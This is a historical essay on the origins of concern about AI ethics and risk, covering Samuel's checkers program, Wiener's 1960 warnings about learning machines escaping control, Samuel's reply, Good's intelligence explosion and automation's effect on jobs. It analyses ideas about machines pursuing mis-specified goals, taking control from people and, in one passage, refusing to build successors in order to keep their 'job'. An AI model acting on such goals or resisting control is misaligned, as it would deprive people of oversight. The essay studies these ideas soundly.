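# How concern about the ethics, philosophy and social effects of artificial intelligence arose

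## Background: the machines, the fields and the dates

Concern about the ethics, philosophy and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) is about as old as the electronic computer. From the 1940s onward, mathematicians, engineers, philosophers and social scientists argued over whether machines could think, whether people could keep control of machines that learn, what automation would do to work and political power, and what the builders of computers owed to everyone else. For a long time the subject had no common name. AI became the name of a research field in the mid-1950s, "computer ethics" came into use in the 1970s, and AI safety and AI ethics became organised fields only in the 2010s. The machines also changed, so a writer who worried about thinking machines in 1948 had quite different equipment in mind from one who worried about them in 1985. Some of their disagreements make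 sense only in light of that difference.

### What "thinking machine" referred to

In the 1940s the usual example was a feedback device, which measures the result of its own action, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Engineers had used feedback since the governors of nineteenth-century steam engines. During the Second World War Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for estimating where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and his co-authors, including the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, took a new step by applying one analysis of purposeful behaviour to self-correcting motors, animals and deliberate human action. A few years later the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built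 the Homeostat, which Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes as four connected units that sought a stable pattern of electrical currents and maintained it against outside disturbance.

The stored-program computer then replaced the feedback device as the main example. It keeps its instructions in memory along with its data, so one machine can do any task that someone can write instructions for. *The History of Digital Ethics* (Müller, 2022) traces the early universal computers from Konrad Zuse's Z3 of 1941 through the American ENIAC of 1945 to the Manchester Mark I of 1949, and notes that the military funded most of the machines that followed. Until the 1970s computers were large and expensive, and only corporations, research centres and public bodies had them. Most people therefore thought of "the computer" as a machine that belonged to an institution, which partly explains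 why early critics wrote so much about bureaucracy and control.

Symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols by written rules, was the dominant approach from the 1950s to the 1980s. Its founding event was a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men. The proposers were John McCarthy of Dartmouth, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. McCarthy, a mathematician, preferred the name "artificial intelligence" to "cybernetics". They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can ...". They thought the main obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to write programs that made full use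 of existing computers. Their topics included language, abstraction, networks of artificial neurons and self-improvement, which they thought a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out. They did not list social or moral effects.

The proposal's list included neurons, so it did not commit the field to symbols alone. But the programs that attracted most attention in the following years worked on symbols. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built with J. C. Shaw, searched for proofs of theorems in formal logic. Expectations rose quickly, and by 1965, as Müller recalls, Simon was predicting that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

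Expert systems were the commercial form of this approach in the 1980s. An expert system applies rules gathered from human specialists to cases in a narrow domain. A medical one might hold several hundred rules of the form "if the patient has these symptoms and this test result, then consider this disease". When critics of that decade asked whether a computer should diagnose patients or advise a judge, they usually meant a system of this kind. It could often list the rules behind its answer, but it could not handle a case that its designers had not foreseen.

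From the 1990s, and much more so after 2000, researchers turned to systems trained on data. Designers choose a general form of program with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody writes the rules for the task. Today's chatbots are built this way. The idea is much older than its success, and one of its first convincing demonstrations was a program that played checkers (draughts).

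### Fixed rules and learning: the checkers program

In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, several versions of a checkers program he had developed largely in his spare time. Every version chooses a move by working out its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on, normally at least three moves deep. It scores the board at the end of each sequence. Then it works backward, on the assumption that the opponent will always choose the move leading to the lowest score and the machine the one leading to the highest, and makes the move that comes out best.

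The score is a weighted sum. Apart from a separate term for the number of pieces on each side, it has the form

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

where each f is a number that measures one feature of the board, such as how freely a side can move, and each w is the weight that the feature carries. In a program with fixed rules, a person picks the features and the weights, and they stay as they are however many games the program loses. Samuel first tried something close to this. He fixed four terms and their weights by hand and let the program store the positions it met, some 53,000 in the end, so that it could look them up later. It played good openings and became a "rather better-than-average novice", but its middle game hardly improved.

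In the version that matters here, the program sets the weights for itself. Samuel called the learning player Alpha. It records its score for the present board, and at its next turn it computes a fresh score by looking ahead from the new position. The difference between the two is

delta = later look-ahead score − earlier score

The later figure is more trustworthy because it takes more of the game into account. If Alpha rated a board at +3 and the next look-ahead gives +7, the earlier estimate was too low. The features that counted in Alpha's favour should have had more weight, and those that counted against it less. If delta is negative, the correction runs the other way. Alpha keeps a running record of how often the sign of each feature's contribution has agreed with the sign of delta, and after each move it recalculates the weights from that record rather than changing them directly by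 delta. It can also change which features it uses. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which 16 were active at any time, and a feature that repeatedly showed the weakest correlation went to the back of the reserve list.

For practice, Alpha played against Beta, a copy whose weights stayed fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a crude way to force it out of a poor style of play. The first 28 games were erratic, and at least 20 different features held the top weight at some point, but by the end observers called the program a better-than-average player. After some repairs to the procedure, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games against Beta, lost four and drew six. Samuel concluded that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours of playing time to play better than the person who wrote its program,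 though he did not claim that it had mastered the game. Years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported a much stronger program that still could not outplay the masters.

Samuel did not let the program change the term for piece advantage, which counted having more pieces than the opponent as good. He observed that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away. Forcing the program to include the term also kept it from settling on a useless measure. The learning procedure adjusts weights so that earlier scores agree with later ones, and a measure that never changes could meet that test perfectly. Samuel's example was a program that counts the squares on the checkerboard.

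A learning machine changes how it chooses actions based on past results. In Samuel's program, a person still supplied the goal, the list of features and the method of correction, but the weights came from the games. Samuel could explain how each weight had come about, but he could not have predicted the weights or the moves they would produce.

He also mentioned a more ambitious method, which he called the neural-net approach, in which a randomly connected network is trained by reward and punishment. He expected it to produce general-purpose learning machines eventually, but thought practical devices were a long way off. Modern systems trained on data are much closer to that approach than to his own, since no person gives them a list of 38 features.

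### The fields

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication by feedback in animals and machines, took shape in the 1940s. Wiener formed the name from the Greek word for a ship's pilot, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, and used it as the title of a 1948 book. Asaro notes that historians often date the field to 1943 because two papers appeared that year. Wiener, Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow wrote one about the concept of purpose, and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts wrote the other about nerve cells as elements of a logical calculus.

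Cognitive science is the joint study of mind by psychology, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience, anthropology and AI, and much of it treats thought as computation. Miller (2003), in *The cognitive revolution*, dates its conception to 11 September 1956, when he, Newell and Simon, and the linguist Noam Chomsky all spoke at a symposium at MIT. The field got a settled name and steady funding only after 1976, when the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation became interested in it.

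Computer ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with moral problems that computers create or change. The philosopher Walter Maner proposed the field in 1976, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Wiener with founding it, without naming it, three decades earlier. Brey (2009), in *Computer Ethics*, places its emergence in the 1980s, alongside the personal computer. This fits with the field's first textbook, which appeared in 1985.

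In social studies of computing, sociologists, anthropologists and others do empirical research on how people build and use computers in real settings. The work began in earnest in the 1970s, mostly inside organisations, because they had the computers. Kling (1999), in *What is Social Informatics and Why Does it Matter?*, named it "social informatics", partly because its results were scattered across the journals of several disciplines.

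AI safety is the research field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, and AI ethics is the field that studies fairness, accountability and other moral questions about AI in use. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, date the formalisation of both to the mid-2010s. They trace AI safety's early focus on alignment (making systems act as people intend) to writings on AI as a threat to human existence, and AI ethics to a longer tradition of research on the social impact of algorithms. The two fields overlap. Müller counts a 2012 meeting as the first conference on the ethics of AI, but it was called AGI-Impacts, after "artificial general intelligence", a subject that many people would now class as AI safety.

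### Landmarks, 1948 to 2009

- **1948:** Wiener publishes *Cybernetics*.
- **1950:** The mathematician Alan Turing publishes "Computing Machinery and Intelligence".
- **1956:** The Dartmouth summer project on artificial intelligence takes place.
- **1959:** Samuel publishes his first paper on the checkers program.
- **1966:** Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT publishes ELIZA, a program that imitates conversation.
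- **1968:** Donn Parker publishes "Rules of Ethics in Information Processing".
- **1972:** The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus publishes *What Computers Can't Do*.
- **1976:** Weizenbaum publishes *Computer Power and Human Reason*.
- **1980:** The philosopher John Searle publishes "Minds, Brains, and Programs".
- **1985:** James Moor publishes "What Is Computer Ethics?" and Deborah Johnson the textbook *Computer Ethics*.
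- **1987:** The anthropologist Lucy Suchman publishes *Plans and Situated Actions*.
- **2009:** A panel of AI researchers meets at Asilomar, California, to discuss the long-term future of AI.

### Who disagreed with whom

Wiener held that learning machines could escape the control of the people who used them, and Samuel answered that a machine has no will and carries out only what people have put into it. Wiener also feared that automation would destroy jobs and strengthen those who already held power, whereas Simon expected the economy to find work for the people whom machines displaced. Dreyfus denied that explicit rules could capture human skill, and Searle denied that running a program could amount to understanding. They disagreed with AI researchers who thought both were possible. Weizenbaum considered the question of what computers could do secondary, because he thought people ought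 not to give them certain tasks in any case. McCarthy dismissed this view as moralising. Parker and later computer ethicists sought remedies in professional duties and better policy, although Maner and Johnson disagreed about whether computers had produced any wholly new moral problems. Rob Kling and Suchman objected to predictions based on the machine alone, because they found in their studies that a computer's effects depended heavily on the organisation and situation in which people used it.

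## The argument that learning machines could escape human control

The idea that machines might come to rule their makers is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. It applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) to engines and clocks. Butler argued that machines improve far faster than any animal because inventors produce variations and buyers keep the useful ones. Machines cannot reproduce unaided, but people do that work for them. He expected machines to become the superior race and to feed and look after people roughly the way people look after horses and dogs. The letter called for an immediate war on machines, though it is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this.

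He also argued the other side in a second letter, of July 1865, which treated machines as extensions of the human body that make people stronger and cleverer. Both views reappear in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose imaginary nation has destroyed its advanced machines after a scholar wrote a treatise against them. The scholar argues that machines could become people's masters even though people select which ones to develop, because people come to depend on whatever is useful and then cannot give it up. He reckons that humanity would die out in six weeks if it lost every tool and all mechanical knowledge. On this view, machines could gain control without hostile intentions, since people would hand it over a little at a time.

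Alan Turing reached the same conclusion for other reasons. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, Turing (1951) supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. Once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes this passage in a timeline of early ideas about the risks of AI. Turing said that people would have to expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. In another broadcast that year, he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. According to *Mocking AI Panic*, he thought that the danger, if it came at all, would almost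 certainly come within the next millennium.

Turing did not explain why machines that think better than people would end up in charge of them. The best mathematician in a country does not usually govern it, and a machine that only answers questions cannot control someone who ignores the answers. Butler's explanation applied to steam engines as much as to clever machines. Norbert Wiener offered an explanation based on how learning machines work, which does not require them to be more intelligent than people.

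### Wiener's article of 1960

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this may make them both effective and dangerous. He adapted the paper, which *Science* published on 6 May, from a lecture he had given to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago the previous December. He wanted readers to reject entirely the common opinion that nothing can come out of a machine unless people have put it in. Many took this opinion to mean that people can always step in and change what a machine does, and so they laughed at Butler. Wiener pointed out that the machines of Butler's day supplied only power, whereas those of 1960 also handled information and did some thinking.

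Wiener's evidence came from games. A perfect player would work out every possible line of play, which is feasible in noughts and crosses but not in checkers. Good human players rely instead on experience, including experience of their opponents. Wiener's example was Horatio Nelson, who could be bold at sea because he knew how little practice the continental navies had. A machine that scores positions with fixed weights seems rigid to its opponents, and a trick that beats it once will always beat it. A machine that revises its weights based on past games loses that rigidity. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such machines were markedly better at checkers than their programmers, and that people who had played against them found their tactics original. He concluded that the machines had escaped from the "completely effective control" of their maker.

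Wiener was writing about Arthur Samuel's checkers program, somewhat inaccurately. Samuel's own figure was eight or ten hours, and his program corrected its weights against its own later scores, whereas Wiener described a machine that compares games won with games lost. These errors don't affect the argument, but the word "control" is more of a problem. Samuel lost games to his program and couldn't predict its moves, but he could still stop it, change its weights or erase it, and nothing it did on the board had any effect elsewhere. The example therefore supports a fairly modest claim, that someone can write a learning program and be unable to foresee what it will do. Wiener needed further arguments to show that such a program could be dangerous.

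One of Wiener's arguments was about time. He accepted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but the machine may finish its task long before they do, and then even sound criticism is useless. He compared this to a car that hits a wall before the driver reacts. Speed alone can cause the problem, so even a machine of modest intelligence can pose it. The argument is weaker where people can slow the machine down without much loss, or can undo what it has done. Wiener knew this, and his main warning was about cases where the machine's action is too fast and irrevocable for anyone to intervene.

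Turing's idea of cutting the power at strategic moments works only if somebody can recognise those moments. Wiener compared people who can turn a machine off but cannot tell what it is doing to patients with locomotor ataxia. These patients may have healthy muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because their bodies send back no information about the position of their limbs. Wiener held that all human action depends on such feedback.

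Then there is the purpose that people give the machine. In Wiener's example, a factory owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and the machinery makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner is bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Suppose, to put figures on it, that the market will take 1,000 bottles a day. Up to that number, output and profit rise together, and the owner has no reason to suspect that the instruction is wrong. Beyond it, output goes on rising while profit falls. In symbols, the machine raises a stated score S, the owner wants some other quantity V, and

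raising S also raises V only within a certain range of conditions.

Better performance does not help outside that range, because a more efficient factory only produces the surplus faster. Samuel's "give-away" checkers is a similar case.

Wiener's most serious case was nuclear war. He thought it likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, as staff officers do. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could adopt a policy that won on points but destroyed the country. Wiener found the same pattern in old stories. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a magic talisman for £200, and gets it as compensation for the death of his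 son in a factory accident. Wiener wrote that when people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener also compared the machine to a slave. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and subservient, and Wiener held that nobody can have both completely. His example was a clever Greek philosopher who belonged to a duller Roman and in practice ran the Roman's affairs. As an argument about machines, this is less secure than the rest of the article, because the Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener gave no reason to think that intelligence would give a machine independent wishes. The comparison does work if it concerns understanding instead of wishes. A master who cannot follow the reasoning of a more capable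 assistant has to accept or reject the advice blindly, and if he usually accepts it, he decides very little himself. Wiener did not think machines had reached this point. He judged the brain far superior in the higher areas of logic and expected it to stay ahead above some level for a long time, although that level would keep rising.

### Safeguards and responsibility in *God and Golem, Inc.*

Four years later, Wiener returned to the question of purposes in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book on cybernetics and religion. He wrote that a learning machine can take over any task that has a clear, objective test of success, such as checkers. The croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland* has no such test, because the balls are hedgehogs that unroll and the Queen keeps changing the rules, so a machine could learn nothing from playing it. Many useful tasks depend on human judgement that is hard to turn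 into formal rules. Trouble comes when somebody gives such a task a clear but wrong test. The designers of a nuclear war game, for example, would have to guess at the damage, because nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. Wiener suspected that the people who guessed lowest would have the most influence, since they could present themselves as patriots.

Wiener considered several safeguards. People normally reach their goals by feedback, comparing their progress with what they expected and turning back if something has gone wrong. If that comparison takes place inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, they lose the chance to turn back. Wiener said he would hate to ride on the first trial of an automatically regulated car unless it had a handle that let him take over. Engineers also design equipment to fail harmlessly, such as a pump that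 empties itself when it breaks down instead of bursting. Wiener called this legitimate and useful but insufficient, because it protects people only against dangers already recognised.

Wiener recommended dividing the work between people and machines. For machine translation, he proposed that the office keep an expert human translator whose judgement it could trust, who would correct a learning machine much as a schoolteacher corrects pupils. The expert would judge whether a translation succeeded, because nobody can write down a test for that. This answers the bottle-factory problem fairly well for translation, where a person can read each result and mistakes can usually be corrected later. It helps much less with deciding whether to press a button in a war, where Wiener had already argued that people would be too slow.

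Some people, he added, would prefer not to keep control. These gadget worshippers, as he called them, admire machines for being fast, obedient and uncomplaining, and want to avoid responsibility for a terrible decision by placing it on a device they cannot fully understand. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, an academic and a psychologist in Seattle, similarly warned in *Science* that a computer's neat and decisive answers encourage people to skip their own value judgements, and that military systems might react too fast for the officers nominally in charge. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for *Fortune*, thought the warning valid but one-sided, because it assumed that people would take the worst possible course. He argued that a company that left its decisions to a machine would soon lose out to smarter competitors. This is a reasonable reply about companies, but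 it has little bearing on a nuclear command system, where nobody can learn from the first mistake. About such systems, Burck said only that experts were already studying the problem of speed.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied to Wiener's article in the same journal on 16 September 1960, calling his reply a refutation. In its central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Its apparent intentions are those the programmer specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". Samuel argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

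Samuel had good grounds for saying so. He had built the best-known learning machine of the time, and he could trace any of its weights back through the record of play to a rule he had written. If the machine wants nothing, then a harmful result is somebody's mistake, and the way to prevent it is to understand more and give better instructions. According to Burck, Samuel expected that programs would one day change their own rules, write programs for other machines and even design more powerful ones. But in each case somebody would first have to show the machine how to proceed, which would take a higher order of understanding than the machine would have, so Samuel concluded that people would remain in control.

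"Derived" can mean two things here. A machine's aim may derive from the programmer's in the sense that somebody could later reconstruct how it followed from the program and the data, or in the sense that it is what the programmer would have wanted. Samuel could show the first for his checkers program. He needed the second to answer Wiener, because the harm in Wiener's examples comes from aims that people specified, not from a will or magic. The bottle factory correctly derives its instruction to keep going from the owner's instruction to maximise output, and the machine in the war game derives its ruinous policy from the official rules of victory.

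Samuel did not concede Wiener's point about foresight, but his account of derived intentions is compatible with it, since an aim can follow from a programmer's rules without the programmer having foreseen it. In his book, Wiener granted that in one sense the designer built in all the machine's unexpected intelligence, but he argued that the designer need not have foreseen the machine's new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener wrote, he should have had no difficulty in winning. Wiener noted that Samuel did beat the program again after some further practice, though Burck, writing in the same year, reported that it beat Samuel consistently. Wiener also observed that a learning machine takes on part of its style from its opponents. The claim that nothing comes out that has not gone in holds for such a machine only if "what went in" includes every game anyone ever plays against it, and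 no programmer specifies those games in advance.

Samuel's reply works better against the comparison with the slave and the idea that machines might rebel. Wiener did write of machines dominating people, and Samuel could fairly ask where in the program the wish to dominate would come from. He is less convincing when he offers a choice between believing in magic and believing that human will is an illusion. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whom Burck also discusses, accepted something close to the second option and argued that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer. A reader who agrees with them can accept everything Samuel wrote about machines and still not be reassured, since human beings also get their aims from inheritance and experience, and they can escape control.

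Samuel allowed for one possible exception. Burck reports that he could imagine people building a machine as complex as the brain, which might then act independently of them. Samuel thought building a reasonable copy was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because so little was known about how the brain's cells connect. He added that if people ever learned enough to do it, their ability to control the result would grow with their understanding. Wiener would have disputed this, because he had argued that people's understanding of a machine can lag far behind its operation. It is also doubtful that people need to understand the connections in advance, since Samuel himself had described a method in 1959 in which reward and punishment would set them.

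Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, opens by calling the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981, P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, asked him to comment on an older paper of Wiener's about automatic machinery. Samuel (1981) praised that paper, which he dated to 1952, as level-headed. Wiener had written in it that machines were dangerous not because they had any independent will but because they embodied "our own stupidities and shortcomings", and Samuel thought this still correct. But he wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and he found it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove largely unjustified. In another version of the comments, Samuel accused those who followed Wiener of blaming the computer for human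 failings. He admitted in his covering letter that he had found it very difficult to disagree so strongly with Wiener and still write a satisfactory review.

The experience Samuel cited in 1981 is weak evidence on this question, because nearly all the computers then in use ran fixed rules and the 1960 article was chiefly about machines that learn. The sentence he admired from the earlier paper is also quite close to the later argument, since the bottle factory embodies its owner's shortcomings rather exactly. Samuel and Wiener agreed that machines had no will of their own, but disagreed about what follows when a fast machine carries out a human mistake. Samuel blamed the human and thought it unfair to blame the computer. Wiener thought that the machine's speed, and the difficulty of seeing what it was doing, turned ordinary mistakes into disasters.

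### Good and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, developed a part of the argument that Turing had only remarked on. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) said that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one. There would then be an "explosion", and people could hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Whether this led to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

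In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described how this might happen. He objected to the saying that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. One program had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by noting that the triangle is congruent to its own mirror image, and some proofs of this kind were better than those the programmers would have thought of. Good thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, people could probably reach the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of the baby Newton or better for a small additional percentage. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than ever before.

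The essay is cheerful and at times playful. Good wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, to avoid conflict between rivals. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. He guessed that it would all happen in 1978. He also mentioned reasons it might not happen. There might be a ceiling on machine intelligence, though he thought this unlikely. An artificial brain above a certain size might have insuperable problems of organisation, as some companies and countries do. One of the volume's editors added a note that certain scientific problems might remain unsolved for a very long time, even with a very good artificial intelligence.

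The version of the argument that later writers quote appeared in 1965, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design even better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction had made this point. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers later took this passage as the basic argument for what people now often call the singularity.

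The argument has several premises, and each could be false. It assumes that people can build the first ultraintelligent machine. Good thought it more probable than not that this would happen in the twentieth century, but it did not. He expected the machine to use a very large artificial neural network that would learn by reward and punishment, much as a child does, so nobody would need a complete theory of meaning to build it. The engineer B. V. Bowden had objected on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence when people could already produce human brains by having children. Good replied that this overlooked the intelligence explosion. If a machine of ordinary ability was possible, he thought, an ultraintelligent one could probably be built for double the cost. He gave no evidence for this estimate, or for his earlier claim that the step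 from baby to Newton was small.

It is hard to deny that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the inference seems to follow almost by definition. But the definition is stronger than the inference requires. A machine that was better than people at designing machines, and bad at everything else, could start the same process. Designing a machine is also only part of producing one. Somebody must pay for it, obtain the components, build it and test it. Good expected the first machine to be extremely expensive, and doubted that anyone would provide the money before a machine existed. Intelligence may reduce such costs and delays without removing them.

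The word "explosion" requires a further assumption, about the size of the steps. Let Dₙ be the ability of the nth machine at designing machines, and let gₙ be the proportional improvement that it manages to put into its successor, so that

Dₙ₊₁ = Dₙ × (1 + gₙ)

If every machine improves on the last by 10 per cent, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as able as the first machine. If the improvement starts at 10 per cent and halves each time, because the easy gains come first, ability levels off at about 21 per cent above where it began. Even with a steady 10 per cent, progress becomes very slow if each machine takes twice as long to design as the one before. In the last two cases each machine still designs a better one, so Good's stated premises are true and his conclusion is false. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the argument as a question about how fast intelligence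 grows when it is used to produce more intelligence. Good did not discuss these growth rates, and without them he was not justified in writing "unquestionably".

Good's argument also requires the machine to design a better one. He recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to do this because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. His answer removes the obstacle but assumes that the machine acts on its own interests, which is awkward in an argument that also relies on the machine being docile.

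The outcome for people depends on the machine's docility, which Good covered in half a sentence, saying that an ultraintelligent machine must be docile enough to tell its designers how to control it. But they would have to trust its advice before they knew how to control it, so they would already need some control for the advice to be worth having. It might be enough to start with a machine only slightly more capable than its designers and ask it for help with the next one, although Good did not propose this. His earlier suggestion of giving the machines the aim of serving human beings does not settle the matter either. Wiener's bottle factory also had an aim that was meant to serve its owner. Wiener's and Good's arguments reinforce each other here, because a mistake in the stated purpose would do more damage in a machine that can out-think anyone who tries to correct it.

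Good nevertheless began the 1965 paper by asserting that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine. He never set out the reasoning in full. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He expected it to create social problems but thought it might also solve them, along with those that microbes and people had already caused. This is a reason to want the machine, but to show that survival depends on building it early, Good would have had to argue that humanity was likely to perish otherwise and that the machine was less dangerous than going without it. He acknowledged that its value might turn out to be negative and that the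 human race might become redundant. In autobiographical notes from 1998, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

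## Automation, jobs and public fear of computers

Norbert Wiener worried about automation before he worried about machines doing things their owners did not intend, the subject of his 1960 article. Even an automated factory that works exactly as intended puts people out of work and gives its owner more power. This danger was easier to explain to the public than the behaviour of learning machines, and it did not depend on machines becoming very clever.

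### Wiener on labour and power

In 1949 a leading American industrial corporation asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms. He refused to advise it, and on 13 August he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, to offer the union his help. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, Wiener (1949) described the technology as fairly simple. A small, cheap, fast computer would receive numbers from photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments. Its output would turn shafts that worked the machinery, and sensors would send the shafts' positions back to the computer so that it could correct itself. Engineers could mass-produce this equipment and program it for different industries. Wiener expected it to lead to "the factory without employees". He guessed that a critical situation would arise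 in ten to twenty years, but that a war could bring large-scale unemployment within two.

Wiener thought keeping silent would not be enough, because other people would soon offer industry the same ideas. He suggested that the unions could either help produce the machines and secure the profits for an organisation dedicated to labour, or try to suppress the ideas completely. He would support either policy without payment. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would have to look for a company with an honest and liberal labour policy, but he admitted that he knew of none that was also strong enough to keep control of the results.

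The proposal about profits keeps the machinery and changes only who gains from it. Wiener expected disaster from automatic factories "in the hands of the present industrial set-up". A union that owned such factories could in principle have shared the income and leisure among its members. He did not explain where the union would find the capital, or what would happen to workers who did not belong to it.

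Little came of the approach. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a later assessment of his forecasts, describes him as frustrated by union leaders who did not see how serious the problem was. Reuther did take up automation, but he was more hopeful about it. In June 1956, according to the news report *Automation in U.S.*, he said that automation and nuclear energy could bring higher living standards, a shorter working week and more leisure. His union of a million members would ask for shorter hours, better lay-off pay and higher pensions, all of which it could bargain for without owning any machines.

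Wiener (1950) put his case to general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which he was finishing when he wrote to Reuther. The first industrial revolution had replaced human muscle, and he predicted that the second would replace low-level judgement, in offices as much as on assembly lines. He made exceptions for the corner grocery, which was too small to justify the equipment, and the garage, where the work was too varied to program. But he called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", and held that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its economic conditions. For example, if a machine does a worker's job for $3 a day, an employer has no reason to pay the worker more than that, even if the worker needs $8 a day to live on. A machine that does the job slightly worse can still undercut the worker if it is cheap enough.

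Wiener thought the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". He partly blamed industrialists, who, he wrote, had taken all the profit they could out of timber and mining and left the public to deal with the damage. Nothing in their tradition, he argued, stopped them from automating quickly and getting out before the crash. He was somewhat less gloomy in the revised edition of 1954, because he had since attended two large meetings where many managers seemed aware of the danger.

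The timetable Wiener gave Reuther was wrong. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* puts American unemployment at around 6 per cent when he was writing and around 7 per cent in later decades, compared with 20 per cent in the Great Depression. Over a million factory workers did lose their jobs in the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, but most displaced workers must have found something else to do. The assessment uses an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky to explain why. If a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, 30 units make ten hot dogs in ten buns. If a machine halves the labour for a hot dog, some workers can move to making buns, and the same 30 units make fifteen of each. A reader replied that Wiener had been writing about a time when nobody would pay for an average person's judgement, which had not yet come. This is a fair defence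 of the argument in Wiener's book, but the dates he gave Reuther were still wrong.

His other fear was about political power, which he expressed most fully in answering a review of *Cybernetics*. In the review, published in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, the Dominican friar Père Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would gather data on production, markets and opinion and calculate the most favourable decision. The state would become the best-informed player in every human game, and could offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation. Dubarle did not expect such a machine soon, because people keep changing the rules of their affairs, which spoils the predictions. He thought the predictions could become stable only if a skilled player exploited the ignorance of the masses or if people willingly handed their decisions to a few.

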